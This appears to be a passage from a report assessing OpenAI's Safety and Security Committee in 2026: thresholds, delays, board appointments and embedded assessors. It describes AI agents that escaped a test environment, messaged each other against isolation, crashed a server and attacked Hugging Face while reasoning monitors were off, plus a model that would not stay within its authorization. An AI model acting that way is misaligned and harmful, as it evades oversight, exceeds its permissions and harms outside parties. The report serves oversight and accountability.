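OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework only six days before the panel received its evidence, so the document may have had little influence on the grades. None of the ratings covers the disputed breakup of the Preparedness team in July 2026 or OpenAI's release decisions after it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

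The assessors agree most clearly about OpenAI's thresholds. The Midas Project called them vague, the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make them measurable, and Stelling and colleagues found few numbers in them, with one good exception. OpenAI would treat a model as Critical for self-improvement if the model could produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Such a threshold gives the SSC something definite to enforce. Where the wording is looser, the committee has to rely on judgment, and outsiders would need to know its reasoning to assess its decisions.

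No assessor has observed the committee's meetings. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. OpenAI's scores could therefore be the same whether the SSC's members question management hard and win changes that OpenAI never announces, or approve whatever comes before them.

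## What does the public record show of the committee at work?

The SSC's chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. There is little other public evidence of its decisions, and its role in OpenAI's main safety events in 2026 is mostly unknown.

### Reviews and delays

The earliest review on record, from September 2024, is of OpenAI's o1 model. The committee examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI reported this without saying what the committee concluded or whether it asked for changes. The same post announced the committee's new membership, so the original committee, which included Altman and five employees, probably did at least some of the work. The review shows that the committee saw evidence about a specific model, but not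 whether it would resist management.

In an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He did say that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers it already had. He said its remit included the effects of chatbots on people's mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

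Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions its questions, or its requests for more data "prior to final review", had delayed a model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, also reports that he recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

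This is the best evidence that the SSC does more than listen to briefings. The phrase "final review" also suggests that the committee looks at some models before launch, which Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework does not require.

Even with this testimony, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait over a dangerous ability would both count as delays. Both formal requests may also predate the October 2025 agreements, in which case they would not show how the contractual approval right works. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for delays that caused the company little trouble.

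According to a Fortune article that Not For Private Gain cites, a watchdog claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated California's frontier AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim. Under that law, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The public record also does not show whether the SSC reviewed this release.

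### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

Warning signs had appeared over the previous two months. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models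 were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. The company later acknowledged that its monitors for checking models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

OpenAI's staff made safety and security decisions throughout this period, such as whether to continue a test, how closely to supervise it, and when to resume. The SSC is supposed to oversee how the company makes such decisions, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in what followed.

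The committee's role after the attack is a little clearer, since OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own investigation of how the agents had behaved and worked together. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress had also demanded urgent action to find out what happened. Not For Private Gain, writing after both investigations came out, still did not know what the committee had known before the attack.

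Part-time directors can't reasonably be expected to hear about every crashed server or approve every test. It is fairer to ask whether OpenAI had a rule for reporting escapes to the committee, and whether the committee had ever asked which tests the monitors covered. If there was no such rule and the committee never asked, the failure lies in the "processes and practices" that the SSC exists to review. If the committee did hear about the problems in May or June, it would have to explain why the tests continued.

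The incident also exposed a limit of the committee's clearest power, which is to halt a release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, was writing about outside testers, but the argument applies equally to the SSC. Halting a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still training or testing it. To reduce that risk, the committee would have to oversee development closely, and its authority to stop work at that stage is less certain.

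### The training pause and Astra

OpenAI paused some training and evaluation in August after making a preliminary finding that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began to require its strictest security for any work involving those models. Some of that work already met the standard and continued, but on 18 August a "significant number" of training and evaluation workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

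The pause is a point in OpenAI's favour, since time on its largest computing clusters is expensive and its competitors were still training. Not For Private Gain cites it as an example of the company following its Preparedness Framework. But the group attributes the pause to the company and does not connect the SSC with the pause, the restart or the designation. The written procedure assigned the decision to OpenAI's leadership.

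An independent judgment would have been particularly useful here, because the framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI listed the measures it was taking, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection against theft of the model, and additional monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it already needed them. The measures may well have been good, but somebody had to decide whether they were sufficient without a published standard. Approval by the SSC would carry more weight than management's own assurance.

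At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In other words, it did not reliably stay within its permissions, which was also the problem in July.

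The committee's powers are meant to make it possible to withhold a finished model. But OpenAI's leadership can also withhold one without the committee's prompting, so this decision can't be counted with the two delays Kolter described.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the SSC and two other bodies because those bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was overseeing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR.

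Korbak and colleagues do not set out OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, but they respond to several accusations that they understood to be circulating:

- A leak to The Information, a technology news site, about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. All three deny being the source, and add that the article damaged their own work.
- Improper contact with outside organisations. Korbak maintains that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies at a time when the company was still writing the rules for the investigation. Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. He says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
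- Access to an executive's email. Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked for the access to be removed, which the IT department failed to do. She says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also mention an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

This account comes from people with an obvious interest in defending themselves. The company holds the evidence that could confirm or contradict it, such as access logs and the policies in force at the time. The SSC is in a much better position than the public to ask for that evidence.

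The writers were more concerned about the effect on their former colleagues. They argued that employees would stop raising concerns and working openly with outside experts if conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. They asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for such work, keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would benefit from regular contact with its safety and security teams. That contact is much less useful to the committee if staff are afraid to speak frankly.

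The request about monitoring also concerns Astra. Researchers can currently read much of a model's reasoning in the text it produces while working on a problem, and check that text for signs of deception. Korbak had been investigating why this had become harder with Astra-class models. His account is first-hand evidence that the models had become harder to monitor, though it does not confirm press reports about the cause. A committee that takes its job seriously would want to know how much harder before agreeing to a release.

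### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles included time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them.

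The first agreements followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which do research on AI safety or on how models work. The terms differ:

- Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, during training, evaluations and use within the company. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stressed that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
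- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

This is less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee with a serious concern might well decide not to approach them under those conditions, especially so soon after the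 dismissals.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four organisations are good choices and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House commitments and did not mention the earlier pledge.

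The rules for handling disagreements will matter once the assessors find something embarrassing. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, and how long assessors must wait before publishing. Apollo has some protection because it can say publicly if limits on its access prevent it from reaching a conclusion.

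The assessors could be very useful to the SSC, which depends on the company for most of its information. They will see parts of training and internal use that a part-time director would not, and they do not report to the people whose work they examine. This would help only if the committee received their full findings rather than a summary by management.

### A new director, staff and the written consent

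In November 2025, Not For Private Gain listed five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. Three directly concern the SSC: a new independent director with relevant expertise, resources for the committee, and more transparency, including publication of the 2024 written consent that defines the committee's authority.

OpenAI has done best on the first. Its July 2026 board appointments, David Vélez and Robin Vince, did not help, because both joined the company's board as well as the nonprofit's, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Paul Christiano's appointment in September was different. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior government adviser, and the OpenAI Foundation specified that in that role he would recuse himself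 from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. He meets that requirement as Not For Private Gain describes it, because the group interprets the California and Delaware terms the same way and does not rely on the word "current" in the California memorandum.

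In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

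A board looking for a rubber stamp seems unlikely to have chosen him. But he is only one member of the committee, and outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

The public record shows much less progress on resources. In its September update, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reflect his view of the SSC, but it does not suggest that the nonprofit was assembling an oversight team.

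The committee could have help that OpenAI has not announced, such as employees on loan from the company or outside consultants. No budget for the committee is public. Lack of money would not plausibly explain a shortage of staff, since the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by 2026. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources.

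OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, published in May. It is hard to know how many people the job involves managing, because of a later dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

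OpenAI had still not published the written consent when Not For Private Gain asked for it again in September 2026. The group also wanted OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, to disclose when the SSC had delayed releases, what it had known before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of the committee's discussions confidential, such as those about unfixed security flaws, but those reasons hardly apply to a document that sets out what the committee is allowed to do.
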